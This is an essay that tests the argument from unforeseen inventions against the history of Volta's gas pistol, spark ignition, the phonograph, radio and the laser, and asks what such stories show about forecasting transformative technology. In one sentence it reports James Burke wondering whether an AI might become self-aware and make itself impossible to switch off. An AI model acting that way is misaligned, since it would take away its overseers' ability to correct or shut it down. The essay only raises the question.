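# Unforeseen inventions as evidence about forecasting transformative technology

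## The argument from unforeseen inventions

The argument from unforeseen inventions is that nobody today can predict where present inventions will lead, because nobody could have done so in the past. It relies on cases in which an inventor makes something for one purpose and, long afterwards, somebody else turns it into part of something much more important. The best-known example begins with a device that tested for dangerous gas by setting off a spark in a sample of it. The device led to the spark plug, the spark plug to the petrol engine, and the engine to the car and everything that followed from it. Nobody who watched the first spark could have predicted any of these developments.

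An invention chain is a sequence of inventions in which, according to the person telling the story, each made the next possible. An unforeseen use is an important later use that neither the inventor nor informed contemporaries predicted. The gas story requires that each invention did make the next possible and that the people at the start of the chain did not predict what came at the end.

### Burke's *Connections*

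The popular form of the story goes back to *Connections*, a 1978 BBC television series and companion book by James Burke, a British broadcaster and historian of science. The gas device appears in the sixth episode, transcribed online in organism.earth's *Thunder in the Skies* (1978). Burke's version is longer and odder than the retellings. It begins when Europe turned colder in the thirteenth century and houses needed chimneys and glass windows. Glassmakers used up the forests for fuel, and English manufacturers turned to coal, which led to cheap iron and, because mines flooded, to the steam engine. John Wilkinson, the ironmaker who bored accurate cylinders for James Watt's engine, had a brother-in-law, the chemist Joseph Priestley. Priestley heated substances in gun barrels that Wilkinson gave him free, exploded the gases with an electric spark, and wrote about it to Alessandro Volta in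 Como.

In 1776, Burke goes on, Volta found marsh gas (methane) bubbling up from Lake Maggiore. He had already devised a portable way to store static electricity. He ordered a glass pistol with two wires inside that almost touched, filled it with the gas, corked it and sent a spark between the wires. The gas exploded. Volta thought of two uses for the pistol: an electric bomb, which came to nothing, and a tester for the "bad air" then wrongly blamed for malaria. Investigators used such instruments to test cesspits, bogs and sewers for thirty years, but Burke counts the pistol as a bit of a flop. In 1899 the Daimler company replaced the red-hot tube that lit the fuel in its engines, because the tube kept firing at the wrong moment and sometimes blew up the car. The replacement was an electric ignition that Burke describes as "the direct descendant of Volta's pistol".

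In Burke's account, the gas comes from marshes, not mines, and the chain continues past the car to the jet airliner. This summary does not assess how much of his account the historical record supports.

Burke argues that inventions come from a combination of accidents, needs and borrowings, and that lone genius explains rather little. His model case is the steam engine, which depended on the flooding of the mines, Thomas Newcomen's pumping engine, a type of boiler that Newcomen copied from brewers, Watt's separate condenser and Wilkinson's machine for boring cannon. On this account, the condenser was the only vital part that Watt invented. *Connections* treats eight modern technologies in this way: the computer, the production line, telecommunications, the aeroplane, the atomic bomb, plastics, the guided rocket and television. Burke explains on the Simon & Schuster page for the book that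 he chose them because they may do most to shape the future. According to the description of the book in *Books : reviews*, the forces behind them include craftsmanship, a changing climate, ambition, greed, religious belief and war.

The reviewer there, who loved the series on rewatching it after forty years, cautions that each episode follows only one line of events among many. The same events led to many other things, and the technology at the end also depended on events that Burke leaves out.

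Burke's links also differ in kind. Daimler's engine could not have run without a piston, so someone had to invent the piston first. Priestley's letter to Volta is a much weaker link. Burke himself remarks that everybody was investigating the gases in air at the time, and Volta might well have done the same work without the letter. If each invention has to make the next possible, then much of a Burke episode is a series of occasions and acquaintances rather than a chain of inventions. This is because Burke chooses links for surprise. He told Dobrijevic (2023), in *James Burke discusses revival of famous 'Connections' docuseries*, that he starts from the ending and reads backwards, looking each time for a predecessor that will surprise people.

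At the start of the second episode, *Death in the Morning* (organism.earth, 1978), Burke tells viewers that we can't see the future and "have to guess about tomorrow". He adds that nobody who invented or changed anything ever knew "what the full effects of his actions would be". The word "full" makes this a weaker claim than the view that technology is unpredictable, which some people cite Burke to support. Most people can predict the main effects of moving house, for example, even though nobody knows the full effects.

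Burke ended the series more hopefully. In the last episode, according to TheTVDB's *Yesterday, Tomorrow and You*, he looked back over the earlier programmes for the common factors in change and asked whether people could recognise those factors while they were still at work. His answer in the last chapter of the book, according to Boffey (2015) in *This week we're reading*, is that looking at how past innovations arose lets us guess where future ones will come from, though never exactly what they will be.

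### Burke's own forecasts

Burke has been forecasting for most of his career, and his record is mixed. Evans (2013) reports in *Forty years until we get "personal nanofactories"?* that around 1973 Burke predicted the widespread use of personal computers, the mass storage of sensitive information and a political fight over identity cards. Evans considers this astoundingly accurate. Burke later told Educom Review's *Making the Connections* (1998) that Oxford and Cambridge would go out of existence, probably "rather fast", and that universities without walls would replace them, but both universities still exist.

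Burke's most frequent forecast is the nanofabricator, a machine that would build objects atom by atom out of dirt, air, water and acetylene gas. In *Transcript*, an interview that the podcast You Are Not So Smart rebroadcast in February 2015 (McRaney 2015), he says the general opinion is that the machine is 40 to 50 years away. He says everyone on the planet would have one within two years after that, because the first thing a fabricator makes is another fabricator. Supplying eight billion people takes about 33 doublings, so every machine would have to copy itself roughly every three weeks, without delay. Burke expects vested interests to fight the machine to the end, but he doesn't explain how it could still reach everyone within two years. He also expects it to destroy commercial society all at once, and admits that he has not yet seriously tackled the problem of the transition.

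Burke's predicted date for the machine has varied. Evans reports that in 2013 he expected it in forty years, or about 2053, while Boffey reports 2043. In late 2023 Burke told Ward (2023), in *Syndesiology with James Burke*, that such a machine already operates "at a very simple level". That claim has some support, since Evans mentions a working molecular assembler that David Leigh unveiled at the University of Manchester in January 2013, with plans to modify it to make penicillin. But the machine Burke described to the BBC could make a bottle of Chardonnay or a house.

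The Ward interview was prompted by a new six-part *Connections*, in which Burke starts each episode from a change that has not happened yet. The endings he chose were nearly free energy, the further development of the internet, genetics, lifelike avatars, predictive analytics and the nanofabricator. He told Dobrijevic that he expects artificial intelligence to equal the processing capabilities of the human brain "fairly early". He thinks it will put everybody out of work and that people will then find something else to do. He also thinks it could be the greatest tool for developing and sharing knowledge since writing. His one serious question is whether such a system might come to know what it is and make itself impossible to switch off.

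James Burke's later predictions clearly conflict with his 1978 statement that we can't see into the future. The conflict is clearest in the first episode of his new series, which, according to 0tralala's *Connections with James Burke* (2023), opens with quantum computers that will predict the future to a high degree of accuracy.

Burke can partly defend himself by saying that his thesis covers the exact nature of an invention and its side effects, and that his forecasts only follow research already under way. This defence works fairly well for personal computers, which were a reasonable guess in 1973 for anyone watching the industry, but badly for the nanofabricator, because he specifies the machine, its raw materials, a rough date and the political order it will bring down.

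Burke can also say that these are guesses, and that he told people to guess. In the McRaney interview he proposes government "Departments of the Future", which would continually review what laboratories are working on and ask the public whether it wants the results. When McRaney says he takes some comfort from how badly people predict, Burke answers that nanotechnology could turn out very good or horrendously bad, and that people ought to think about which they want. That is a decent reason to think ahead, but it doesn't answer McRaney's point about the poor track record of predictions.

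The new format also weakens the chains as evidence. In 1978 the aeroplane at the end of the episode existed, so a viewer could at least ask whether the steps led to it. A chain from Louis XIV's wig to the nanofabricator ends in a device that nobody has built, and the earlier links give no reason to expect it.

### Four claims that the story may support

People who tell the gas story today usually want to draw a conclusion about transformative technology, meaning technology that changes economic and social life about as much as the industrial revolution did. Often the conclusion is about sudden radical change, meaning a transformation that takes a few years rather than decades. They could draw at least four different conclusions, which are easy to confuse, and each needs its own evidence.

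The claim closest to the story is that nobody can predict the uses of an invention. To support it, one has to find out what the inventor and informed contemporaries expected by reading what they wrote. A later storyteller's surprise at the outcome is not enough. Even Burke's sixth episode has cases that don't fit this claim well. Newcomen built his engine to drain mines, and it was used for that. In 1901 Wilhelm Kress, an Austrian piano maker, ordered a Daimler engine of an exact power and weight because he wanted to fly a seaplane off a lake. The factory sent one twice as heavy and the seaplane never left the water, but Kress had foreseen that an engine could power an aircraft.

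A different claim is that nobody can predict when an invention will arrive. Kress had the right idea about engines and aircraft but could still have been very wrong about when flight would arrive. Testing this claim requires comparing dated forecasts with the years in which the inventions appeared. The gas pistol story is not evidence for or against it, because no one in the story forecasts a date.

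Another claim is that nobody can predict the size of an invention's effect. Someone in 1899 who predicted that cars would carry people about would have been right about their use, but could have missed almost everything else that cars did to towns and daily life. Burke's example of oil is similar. When Edwin Drake struck oil in Pennsylvania in 1859, whale oil for lamps was getting expensive, and the new oil was meant for lamps. Testing this claim requires estimates of the effect made beforehand and some measure of it afterwards.

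The last claim, that change comes suddenly, concerns the pace of events, while the other three concern what people can know. How fast a change happens doesn't determine whether people foresee it. Testing the claim requires measuring how quickly people adopted the technology and how quickly output, wages or habits changed. Burke's own dates don't look sudden. Volta's pistol came 123 years before Daimler's ignition, and Newcomen's first working engine in a mine (1712) came 63 years before Wilkinson's first cylinders for Watt (1775). But Burke also holds that widespread change begins only once all the parts have come together, which a reader could take to mean a long build-up followed by rapid change.

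Burke accepts sudden change for the nanofabricator but, in practice, rejects the other three claims, which shows that the claims are separable. He says what the machine will be used for, gives it a date, describes an enormous effect and expects it to spread in two years.

In the debate about AI, people who expect sudden radical change cite unforeseen inventions to argue that people miss what is coming until it arrives. Those who expect gradual change cite the same inventions to argue that confident forecasts of upheaval deserve little trust and that inventions take generations to matter.

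### What to ask of the argument

Anyone who has to judge an argument of this kind, or make one, can put these questions to it in order:

1. Did the chain happen? Did each invention make the next possible, or did it only come earlier?
2. What exactly did people fail to foresee: the use, the date, the size of the effect, or some harm?
3. Why did they fail to see it, and do the same reasons apply to the technology now in dispute?
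4. How does the story compare with forecasts that people wrote down in advance and that someone later scored?
5. How much of the surprise comes from already knowing the ending, and how much from a storyteller who went looking for surprising cases?
6. If the conclusion is that change will be sudden, does the history support it?
7. If the conclusion is that change will be slow, or that there is nothing to worry about yet, does the history support that any better?

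## Checking the chain: from Volta's gas pistol to the spark plug

Most of the devices and people in the gas story are real, but the links between them are much weaker than the argument needs. Alessandro Volta did explode gas with an electric spark in the 1770s, as a petrol engine does today. But good evidence connects only one early engine-maker to Volta's pistol, and his engine was never mass-produced. The best-selling engines from the late 1860s to 1890 ignited their fuel with a flame. The gas detector that begins the popular version is also doubtful, at least as a device used in mines.

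### The pistol and the eudiometer

After finding inflammable gas at Lake Maggiore, Volta first planned to use it in a weapon. By January 1777, according to alessandrovolta.it's *The electro-pneumatic gun*, he had lit the gas with the spark from a flint and had thought of a gun that would burn the gas and oxygen instead of gunpowder. He found only later that an electric spark inside the gun would ignite the mixture directly.

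The electricity came from another of his devices, the electrophorus, a cake of resin and wax with a metal lid. Volta rubbed the cake with a cat skin to charge it, put the lid on, earthed the lid briefly and lifted it off. The lid then carried the opposite charge to the cake. The cake kept its own charge, so he could recharge the lid repeatedly. When he brought the lid to a wire on the pistol, the charge jumped across a gap between two points inside. The spark heated a little of the gas until it burned, the flame spread through the rest, and the hot gas expanded and blew out the cork.

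Museo Galileo's *Electric pistol, Volta type* describes a surviving pistol of about 1780, a green glass flask 12 centimetres long with sealing wax round the electrodes. PATSTEC's *Pistolet de Volta* describes a slightly later metal one that used two volumes of hydrogen to one of oxygen. The gases combine in that ratio to make water, so the explosion uses up both.

The eudiometer, which measures the "goodness" of air (in practice, its oxygen content), depends on the same ratio. Kenyon College describes the most useful form as a stout glass tube, closed at the top, with two electrodes through the glass and its open end in a dish of water. The user lets in a measured volume of air, adds a measured volume of hydrogen and fires a spark. The hydrogen burns with the oxygen to form water, which takes up almost no room, and water from the dish rises to fill the space. The gas that disappears was two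 parts hydrogen to one part oxygen, so the volume of oxygen in the sample is a third of the volume lost.

For example, suppose someone mixes 100 millilitres of ordinary air with 50 of hydrogen. The air holds about 21 millilitres of oxygen, which burn with 42 of hydrogen. The volume falls by 63 millilitres, from 150 to 87, and a third of that loss gives the volume of oxygen, 21 millilitres. The mixture needs more than enough hydrogen, or some of the oxygen stays unburned and the answer comes out too low.

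Historians disagree about whether the pistol or the eudiometer came first. Museo Galileo's *Voltaic pistol* describes the pistol as paving the way for the eudiometer, while Kenyon College describes it as developing from the eudiometer. Volta worked on both in 1776 and 1777, so little time separates them, but the order matters. If the pistol came first, the line to the engine starts with the pistol and the eudiometer is a side branch.

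Volta proposed many other uses for the pistol. He experimented with firing it from a distance through a wire, and planned to set one off in Milan from Como, with the wire on insulating poles. The website alessandrovolta.it also lists a storm-warning device and a bomb. He wanted to build a gas lamp too, but according to Museo Galileo's *Volta's lamp-lighter* it would have had to store too much gas, so he made a hydrogen lamp-lighter instead. None of these proposals was an engine, though the wire to Milan roughly anticipated the telegraph.

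Other experimenters took up the pistol quickly. Ingen-Housz, in *Account of a New Kind of Inflammable Air or Gass* (1779), describes one that two men in Amsterdam showed him in November 1777. It had a strong glass cylinder with a piston, and a brass barrel holding a loose bullet. The piston drew in air and gas, a spark fired them, and the bullet hit an oak board eight or ten feet away so hard that it bounced back past the spectators. This pistol had most of the parts of an engine: a cylinder, a piston, a mixture of fuel and air, and a spark. But the piston was only used to load the gun, and the explosion drove the bullet instead of the piston.

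In London the next year, Ingen-Housz replaced the gas with the vapour from a few drops of ether. His first shots failed because he had used too much ether or not mixed it properly with the air, roughly the problem a carburettor later solved for petrol. He did not think of an engine either. He considered Volta's hope that gas might replace gunpowder and concluded that "little more than a pleasing amusement" could come from the force of any inflammable air. Ingen-Housz was an informed contemporary, so his verdict is evidence that the engine was an unforeseen use.

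### Was it ever a mine detector?

In organism.earth's transcript, Burke never says the pistol was used in mines. The same episode does discuss mines, but only because they flood, and someone retelling it from memory could easily connect the pistol to them. The museums don't support the mine version either. They describe marsh gas, laboratory measurements and lecture-room explosions.

Burke also confuses two tests. He describes bad air as air that explodes, but to the user of a eudiometer it is air with too little oxygen, which need not contain any inflammable gas.

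Miners used a flame to detect methane in coal mines, which they called firedamp. According to Adams, in *Humphry Davy and the Murder Lamp*, the miner's safety lamp is primarily a methane detector, because the colour and shape of the flame show how much firedamp is in the air. When he wrote, every pit deputy (an official responsible for safety underground) still had to carry one, although mines had long been lit by electricity.

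A plain spark test would have been a poor substitute for the flame of a safety lamp, which changes well before methane reaches an explosive level. Methane in air explodes only when it makes up roughly 5 to 15 per cent of the mixture. A spark would therefore not reveal 3 per cent methane, and if a sample exploded at 6 per cent, a naked light could already set off the mine. A chemist above ground could have measured the methane in a bottle of mine air with a eudiometer, but miners need a warning on the spot. Engineers later made a portable electrical instrument that burned the gas on a platinum wire heated by two dry cells, but it came too late to be an ancestor of the spark plug.

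So the mine-safety version has no good support. Someone may have taken a eudiometer down a mine, but that would not make mine safety the purpose of Volta's device.

### Who saw an engine in the pistol?

The idea of driving a piston with an explosion is about a century older than the pistol. Sharp describes in *Internal combustion engine* how Christiaan Huygens and Denis Papin built a gunpowder engine in 1678 and 1679. The explosion drove the air out of a cylinder, and atmospheric pressure then pushed the piston in. Volta's pistol could at most have suggested a better fuel and a better way to light it.

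The first person to put such an engine on wheels was probably Isaac de Rivaz, a Swiss official who spent fifty years inventing things in his spare time. Michelet (1965) reconstructed his work from his manuscripts in *Comment le "démon des découvertes" hanta Isaac de Rivaz, magistrat valaisan*. De Rivaz began in 1775 by trying to shrink a steam engine to fit a carriage. In 1782 he thought of using the explosive force of gases instead and tried gunpowder, which damaged his apparatus. He returned to the problem in 1791 with gas distilled from coal, drew the mechanism in 1799, and fitted an engine to a cart in 1802. In October 1813 a larger cart climbed a street in Vevey carrying four people and 1,428 pounds of stones. Then a chain broke, and the haulier who had contracted to use the cart gave up. A professor from Lausanne later tried it and found that it stopped after about twenty feet and needed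 another explosion to start again.

De Rivaz may well have taken his spark from the pistol. *Twilight of the Steam Age, Part 1*, a history of early combustion engines, states that he used exactly Volta's spark mechanism, and cites Lyle Cummins's history of the engine. But according to Sharp, a battery supplied the spark, and The Open University dates Volta's battery to 1800, more than twenty years after the pistol. De Rivaz also used gunpowder in his first trials, which would be odd if a gas pistol had given him the idea in 1782.

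Michelet quotes him predicting that such carts could go much faster than the best horses, and that people could hardly imagine what speeds they would dare to attempt with such a light, small and cheap engine. So within about forty years of the pistol, someone working on a spark-ignition engine had predicted fast motor vehicles.

The best-documented link is a classroom demonstration. In 1843 Eugenio Barsanti, a priest in his early twenties who was teaching in Volterra, built a Volta pistol to show his pupils. According to the Barsanti and Matteucci Foundation's *The history of the invention*, he repeated the experiment many times and realised that the explosion could supply motive power. The pistol is still in the town museum. Museo Galileo and the Institution of Mechanical Engineers' *Explosion of creativity* give the same account.

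The foundation exists partly to promote Barsanti's claim, and the other two accounts may have the same origin. The surviving pistol proves that he had one, but not that it gave him the idea. Still, the accounts agree on a person, a place, a date and an object, which is far more evidence than there is for the rest of the chain. They disagree about when Barsanti began working with the engineer Felice Matteucci: the institution gives 1845 and the foundation about 1851. A foundry produced the first prototype in 1853, and the partners patented it in England the next year, according to Museo Galileo.

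Barsanti died of typhoid in 1864 while negotiating to have the engine mass-produced in Liège. Three years later two Germans, Nicolaus Otto and Eugen Langen, exhibited an engine in Paris that Lawton, in *Some Early Internal Combustion Engines*, calls almost identical. In both engines, the explosion throws a piston freely upwards, and the piston does its work on the way down. *The priority*, from the Barsanti and Matteucci Foundation, reports that German historians thought the later engine might be an improvement of the Italian one. If it was, Otto and Langen took the free piston from the Italian engine, but they lit the gas with a flame.

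### Flame, hot tube and spark

Gas engines usually used a flame for ignition from the beginning. Samuel Brown, a London cooper who sold gas engines in the 1820s, lit them with a jet of burning gas, and so did Lemuel Wright in his patent of 1833. Flame ignition is harder if the engine compresses the mixture first, because the mixture blows out through any hole that lets the flame in. In 1838 William Barnett patented a solution that put a gas jet inside a hollow, rotating plug. In one position the plug sealed the cylinder while an outside flame lit the jet. A quick quarter-turn then closed the opening to the outside and exposed the burning jet to the compressed gas. If the explosion blew out the jet, the outside flame relit it when the plug turned back.

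Étienne Lenoir, who had a background in electroplating and railway telegraphy, brought the spark into commercial use in Paris in 1860. Lawton describes his ignition system, in which a battery fed an induction coil made of two windings of wire round an iron core. Breaking the battery circuit collapses the core's magnetic field, which induces a very high voltage in the second winding. That voltage drove a spark between two platinum tips, one of them in an insulator at the end of the cylinder. Because Lenoir's cylinder burned gas at both ends, he also needed a distributor, a rotating collar on the crankshaft that sent the current to each end in turn.

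The engine sold, but its ignition gave constant trouble. The spark failed when moisture, oil or carbon coated the platinum tips. The current could also jump the switch before the contacts had closed, which made the timing vary. At 180 revolutions a minute, the crankshaft turns 54 degrees in a twentieth of a second, so a timing error of that size matters a great deal. Lawton writes that engine designers often copied Lenoir's system, then abandoned it for flames and later for hot tubes before returning to electricity.

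Otto started by trying to improve Lenoir's engine, so he knew about spark ignition, but he did without it. The engine he and Langen showed in 1867 turned about 12 per cent of its fuel's energy into work, compared with about 5 per cent for Lenoir's, and they sold thousands. In 1876 Otto produced the four-stroke engine, which draws in the mixture, compresses it, burns it and pushes out the exhaust on successive strokes. Most petrol cars still use this cycle. Sharp notes that Otto's four-stroke engine had no spark plug and instead used a sliding valve to let in the flame of a pilot light. According to *Twilight of the Steam Age, Part 1*, Otto's firm and its licensees had sold tens of thousands of these engines by 1890, compared with about 500 for Lenoir.

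Gottlieb Daimler and Wilhelm Maybach worked for Otto's firm until 1882 and then built a smaller, faster engine that ran on petrol. They ignited the fuel mixture with a hot tube, which was closed at its outer end, open to the cylinder, and kept red-hot by a burner. As the piston rose, it squeezed fresh mixture into the tube until the mixture reached the glowing part and caught fire. The device was simple, but the moment of ignition depended on the heat of the tube and the pressure in the cylinder, and the driver couldn't adjust it directly. Burke gives the later engines' speed as a thousand revolutions a minute. At that speed, a timing error of a twentieth of a second equals 300 degrees of rotation, most of a full turn.

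Karl Benz went back to electricity for his three-wheeled car of 1886, which used a battery, an induction coil and a plug with a gap, more or less as Lenoir had done. The weakness of this system on the road was that the battery ran down. A magneto avoids this problem by generating its own current. The engine moves a coil and a magnet past each other, and the changing magnetic field induces a current in the coil.

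The early magnetos that Robert Bosch made in Stuttgart produced a low voltage, and the spark appeared where two moving contacts inside the cylinder pulled apart, with no fixed gap or plug. Daimler probably adopted a system of this kind in 1899. If so, the ignition that Burke called the direct descendant of Volta's pistol resembled the pistol less than Lenoir's did. In 1902 Bosch's engineer Gottlob Honold added a second winding to a magneto, which raised the voltage high enough to jump a fixed gap, and supplied a plug to go with it. Others had patented spark plugs before him, but his was the first high-voltage plug to succeed commercially.

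### Four tests for a link

Someone checking a chain of this kind can put each link through four tests:

1. **Documented transmission.** Does a letter, patent, surviving object or contemporary account show that the later inventor knew the earlier device and drew on it?
2. **Same working principle.** Do the two devices work by the same physical process, or do they only look alike?
3. **No rival route.** Could the later inventor have got the same idea or part from somewhere else?
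4. **Necessity.** Could people have made the later device without the earlier one, perhaps with a different part doing the same job?

The first two tests show whether one invention led to another, and the other two show whether the later invention would not have appeared without the earlier one. Many good stories pass the first two tests but fail the other two.

| Link | Documented transmission | Same working principle | No rival route | Necessity | Grade |
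|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pistol to eudiometer | Pass: same inventor | Pass | Unclear: the eudiometer may have come first | Fail: Priestley had a chemical test for air | Strong, if the order is right |
| Pistol to de Rivaz's carriage | Partial: later historians report it | Pass for the spark | Fail: he began with gunpowder | Fail | Plausible |
| Pistol to Barsanti and Matteucci | Pass | Pass | Fail: gas engines already existed | Fail | Good |
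| Barsanti and Matteucci to Otto and Langen | Unclear: the case rests on resemblance | Partial: free piston, but a flame | Unclear | Unclear | Weak |
| Pistol to Lenoir's ignition | Unclear | Partial: a gap, but with a coil | Fail: he was an electrical inventor | Fail: flames also worked | Weak |
| Lenoir's engine to Otto's | Pass: Otto set out to improve it | Partial: gas engine, but no spark | Unclear | Unclear | Good, but not for the spark |
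| Otto's engine to Daimler's | Pass: Daimler worked for Otto's firm | Pass | Fail: Benz built engines separately | Unclear | Strong |
| Lenoir's ignition to Honold's plug | Partial: designers often copied Lenoir | Pass | Fail: the magneto had its own history | Unclear | Probable |
| Spark plug to the first cars | Pass for Benz, fail for Daimler | Pass for Benz | Fail: hot tubes | Fail | Weak |

No link passes all four tests. The evidence for the link from Otto to Daimler is strong, because two men left Otto's firm and built a lighter version of its engine. Nothing as definite connects Volta to Lenoir, yet the popular story depends most on that link, because Lenoir's engine brought electric spark ignition to market.

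The table also separates two histories that the story merges. The engine passed from Lenoir to Otto to Daimler, losing its electrical ignition along the way. Electrical ignition continued in Benz's car and Bosch's workshop, and returned to Daimler's engines in 1899.

### "Without the pistol, no car"

Daimler sold cars with hot-tube ignition for several years before he adopted electrical ignition, which refutes the claim that the car could not have existed without Volta's pistol. Engines that lit their fuel with a flame had already powered workshops for decades. Diesel engines never needed a spark plug, because they compress the air until it is hot enough to light the fuel.

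It is much closer to the truth to say that there would have been no good petrol car without the spark. A hot tube that fires at the wrong moment is a nuisance at low speed and a serious fault at a thousand revolutions a minute, and the light, fast engine that later drove aircraft needed exact timing. But crediting Volta's pistol, rather than electrical ignition in general, would require showing that nobody else would have thought of lighting gas with a spark. In Burke's own account, Joseph Priestley was exploding gases with electric sparks by 1770, several years before the pistol. The high voltage in Lenoir's engine came from an induction coil, which did not derive from Volta's resin cake.

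The best defence of the link is that the pistol influenced inventors by being widely known. According to Kenyon College, it had become a noisy piece of lecture apparatus by the middle of the nineteenth century, so Lenoir could easily have seen one. Influence of this sort rarely leaves documents, so the lack of them doesn't disprove it. *Twilight of the Steam Age, Part 1* suggests something similar but hedges it with "may", which seems about right. But if lecturers across Europe were exploding gas with sparks, then no single pistol was essential, and an inventor could have picked up the idea almost anywhere. Lawton found little formal sign that the early engine-makers influenced those who came after them, although he assumes they knew what others had tried and why it had failed.

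### How the story goes wrong

People who tell the history of inventions often assume that an early device led to a later one because the two are similar. Two engines in Lawton's paper show how misleading this can be. In 1837 Sir George Cayley, who had flown an unmanned glider and wanted an engine for a flying machine, built one that compressed air, heated it with a coal fire and let it expand against a piston. A modern gas turbine goes through the same cycle, so Cayley had the principle of a future aircraft engine without realising it. In the 1840s Alexander Gordon used a furnace and a blacksmith's bellows to propel a boat with a jet of hot gas, much as a jet engine propels an aeroplane. These similarities alone give no reason to think that the inventors of the jet engine drew on either man's work.

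Leaving out inventors makes the remaining links in the chain look more directly connected than they were. Burke passes from Volta's pistol to Daimler's electrical ignition of 1899 without mentioning Barsanti, Lenoir or Benz. Engines with electrical ignition had been on sale since 1860, and Daimler was catching up with Benz, so the 1899 system looks like an ordinary improvement. Without that history, a viewer would think the spark had been forgotten for most of a century until Daimler's engineers found a use for it.

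The purpose of the device changes too. Volta planned a gun, and then thought of a tester for bad air. Burke kept both the bomb and the tester but focused on the tester, and later retellings turned the bad air into mine gas. Each change makes the story neater, because a safety device for miners has a single humble purpose and contrasts more with the motor car than a gun that doubled as a signal, a storm alarm and a lecture-room toy.

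Dates can be wrong in the same way. Jalopnik's *The Spark Plug Started Out As A Really Dangerous Toy* says that Volta ran the eudiometer on current from his battery, and that lecturers used the pistol in the 1800s. But the eudiometer dates from 1776 or 1777, and the battery only from 1800. Ingen-Housz saw gas pistols fired in Amsterdam in 1777.

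## Sorting what was unforeseen: use, timing, scale or harm

"Nobody foresaw it" can mean that nobody foresaw what people would do with an invention, how much it would matter, when it would arrive or what damage it would do. A person can avoid one of these failures while making another. Ingen-Housz, who thought gas pistols good for little more than amusement, missed a use. Wilhelm Kress, who wanted to fly with a Daimler engine in 1901, saw the use but had no way of knowing when it would arrive. Many well-known stories of failed foresight don't match what the people in them wrote at the time. Some involve a different failure from the one in the popular version, and at least one rests on a quotation that is probably false.

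### Use: the phonograph and radio

Thomas Edison invented the phonograph in 1877, more or less as an office dictation machine. Within a year, he predicted recorded music in *The Phonograph and its Future* (North American Review, 1878), contrary to the usual story that he never imagined people would want the machine for music. He divided its possible uses into those he had already achieved, those that were probable and those that were merely possible, and he left the last group to the newspapers. He also admitted to a "somewhat chaotic condition of mind" about where the lines between these groups fell.

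Edison thought the phonograph's main use would be letters and other dictation, and he designed it for that. A businessman would speak his letter onto a sheet of tinfoil and post it, and his correspondent would play it back. Neither would need a clerk, so the letter would stay private. Edison's list of probable uses also included spoken books for the blind, spelling lessons, talking clocks, advertising, the last words of dying relatives, the speeches of statesmen and a permanent record of telephone calls.

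Edison mentions music twice. In one passage he pictures a friend singing a song on a morning visit and the machine playing it to guests that evening. In the other he expects a cabinet that reproduces the voice of Adelina Patti, the most famous soprano of the day, to replace the musical box. He also expected manufacturers to make any number of copies from one original and sell them, which is quite close to a record industry.

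Edison therefore foresaw recorded music, but he mistakenly ranked it below dictation. One of his remarks shows how he came to build the wrong machine for music. His assistants could follow a newspaper column read into the phonograph without losing a word, and the only loss he noticed was in the quality of the voice, which he called "a non-essential in the practical application". He was right about business letters, but voice quality is essential to a recording of a singer such as Patti.

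Ten years later Edison brought out an improved machine and announced, in *The Perfected Phonograph* (1888), that his predictions had come true. According to Recording History's *Building the American Dictating Machine Industry*, dealers offered it and a wax-cylinder rival, the graphophone, as mechanical replacements for the stenographer. (Recording History dates this to the late 1870s, which must be a slip for the late 1880s.) An article from about that time, reprinted by Bunk, mocks people who "smile incredulously" at the idea that the phonograph will supply music, books and plays at almost no cost, so evidently some people expected cheap recorded music.

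Music caught up with dictation as a use of the phonograph within a few years. In 1892 The Phonogram, the official journal of the American phonograph companies, carried both articles on dictation and a numbered list of musical records for sale.

The most widely circulated version of Edison's predictions is probably misdated. History of Information's *Edison Describes Future Uses for his Phonograph* prints a numbered list, with dictation first and music fourth, and dates it to 1878. The 1878 article discusses the uses under separate headings and doesn't number them. Edison probably drew up the numbered list for the 1888 article, in which he looked back on his predictions. A summary that a forecaster writes ten years later, while claiming success, is worse evidence of what he expected than the original.

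Radio is a better example of a missed use. Guglielmo Marconi and his competitors sold wireless in the late 1890s and 1900s as a telegraph without wires, mainly for messages between ships and the shore. Anybody with a receiver could listen in. The engineers regarded this as a defect and tried to fix it with better tuning, but it later made broadcasting possible.

Even so, broadcasting did not go unforeseen for long. Subscribers in Budapest could listen to news and music over telephone wires from 1893, so sending one programme to many listeners was already a commercial service. In January 1910 the inventor Lee de Forest transmitted opera by radio from the Metropolitan in New York to a handful of listeners. David Sarnoff, a manager at the American Marconi company, later said that he had proposed a "radio music box" for the home in 1915 or 1916. Historians have disputed that date, but he had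 certainly put the idea in writing by early 1920, and Westinghouse's station in Pittsburgh began regular broadcasts that November. The claim that nobody foresaw broadcasting therefore needs a date, since it is fair for the wireless companies of 1900 but false for the radio industry of 1916.

### Scale: the laser

A laser produces an intense, narrow beam of light of a single wavelength. It grew out of the maser, which amplifies microwaves by making energised molecules release their energy in step. Charles Townes, a physicist at Columbia University and adviser to Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, had led the team that built the first maser. From October 1957, he and Arthur Schawlow, a physicist at Bell, worked out how to do the same with light. According to Nokia, which now owns Bell Labs, they wanted a tool for studying molecules.

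The popular story that Bell's patent lawyers turned the laser down comes from Townes himself. Townes (1969), in *Квантовая электроника и технический прогресс*, the Russian translation of an article he had published in *Science* the year before, recalls that the patent department at first refused to apply for a patent. Its reason was that light waves had never been any use for communications, so the invention had little to do with the Bell System's business. Lasers now carry most of the world's telephone and internet traffic through glass fibres.

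People leave out how quickly Bell changed its mind. Patent Yogi lists the patent's filing date as 30 July 1958, about nine months after Townes and Schawlow started work together, so the refusal can't have lasted longer than that. Anderson (1988), in *Being Coherent*, tells the same story and adds that the two men received a patent two years later, but most of that time was spent waiting for the patent office. Bell titled the patent "Masers and maser communications system", claiming the use it had dismissed only months earlier.

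The telephone company's lawyers misjudged scale. They considered light's use in communications and put its value at almost nothing. Many scientists misjudged the laser's importance too. Townes, in *The first laser* (2003), remembers people telling him, half-jokingly, that it was "a solution looking for a problem". When Theodore Maiman built the first working laser in 1960, newspapers wrote about death rays, and a leading physics journal rejected his paper because the editor thought it added little to earlier work.

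Townes was cautious too. In the *Science* article he put the field's revenue at about $200 million a year and expected it to reach $1 billion by 1970 or 1971. But ten years after the patent with "communications" in its title, he still listed cheap communications among the uses that might come later, along with large-screen colour television and wireless power transmission.

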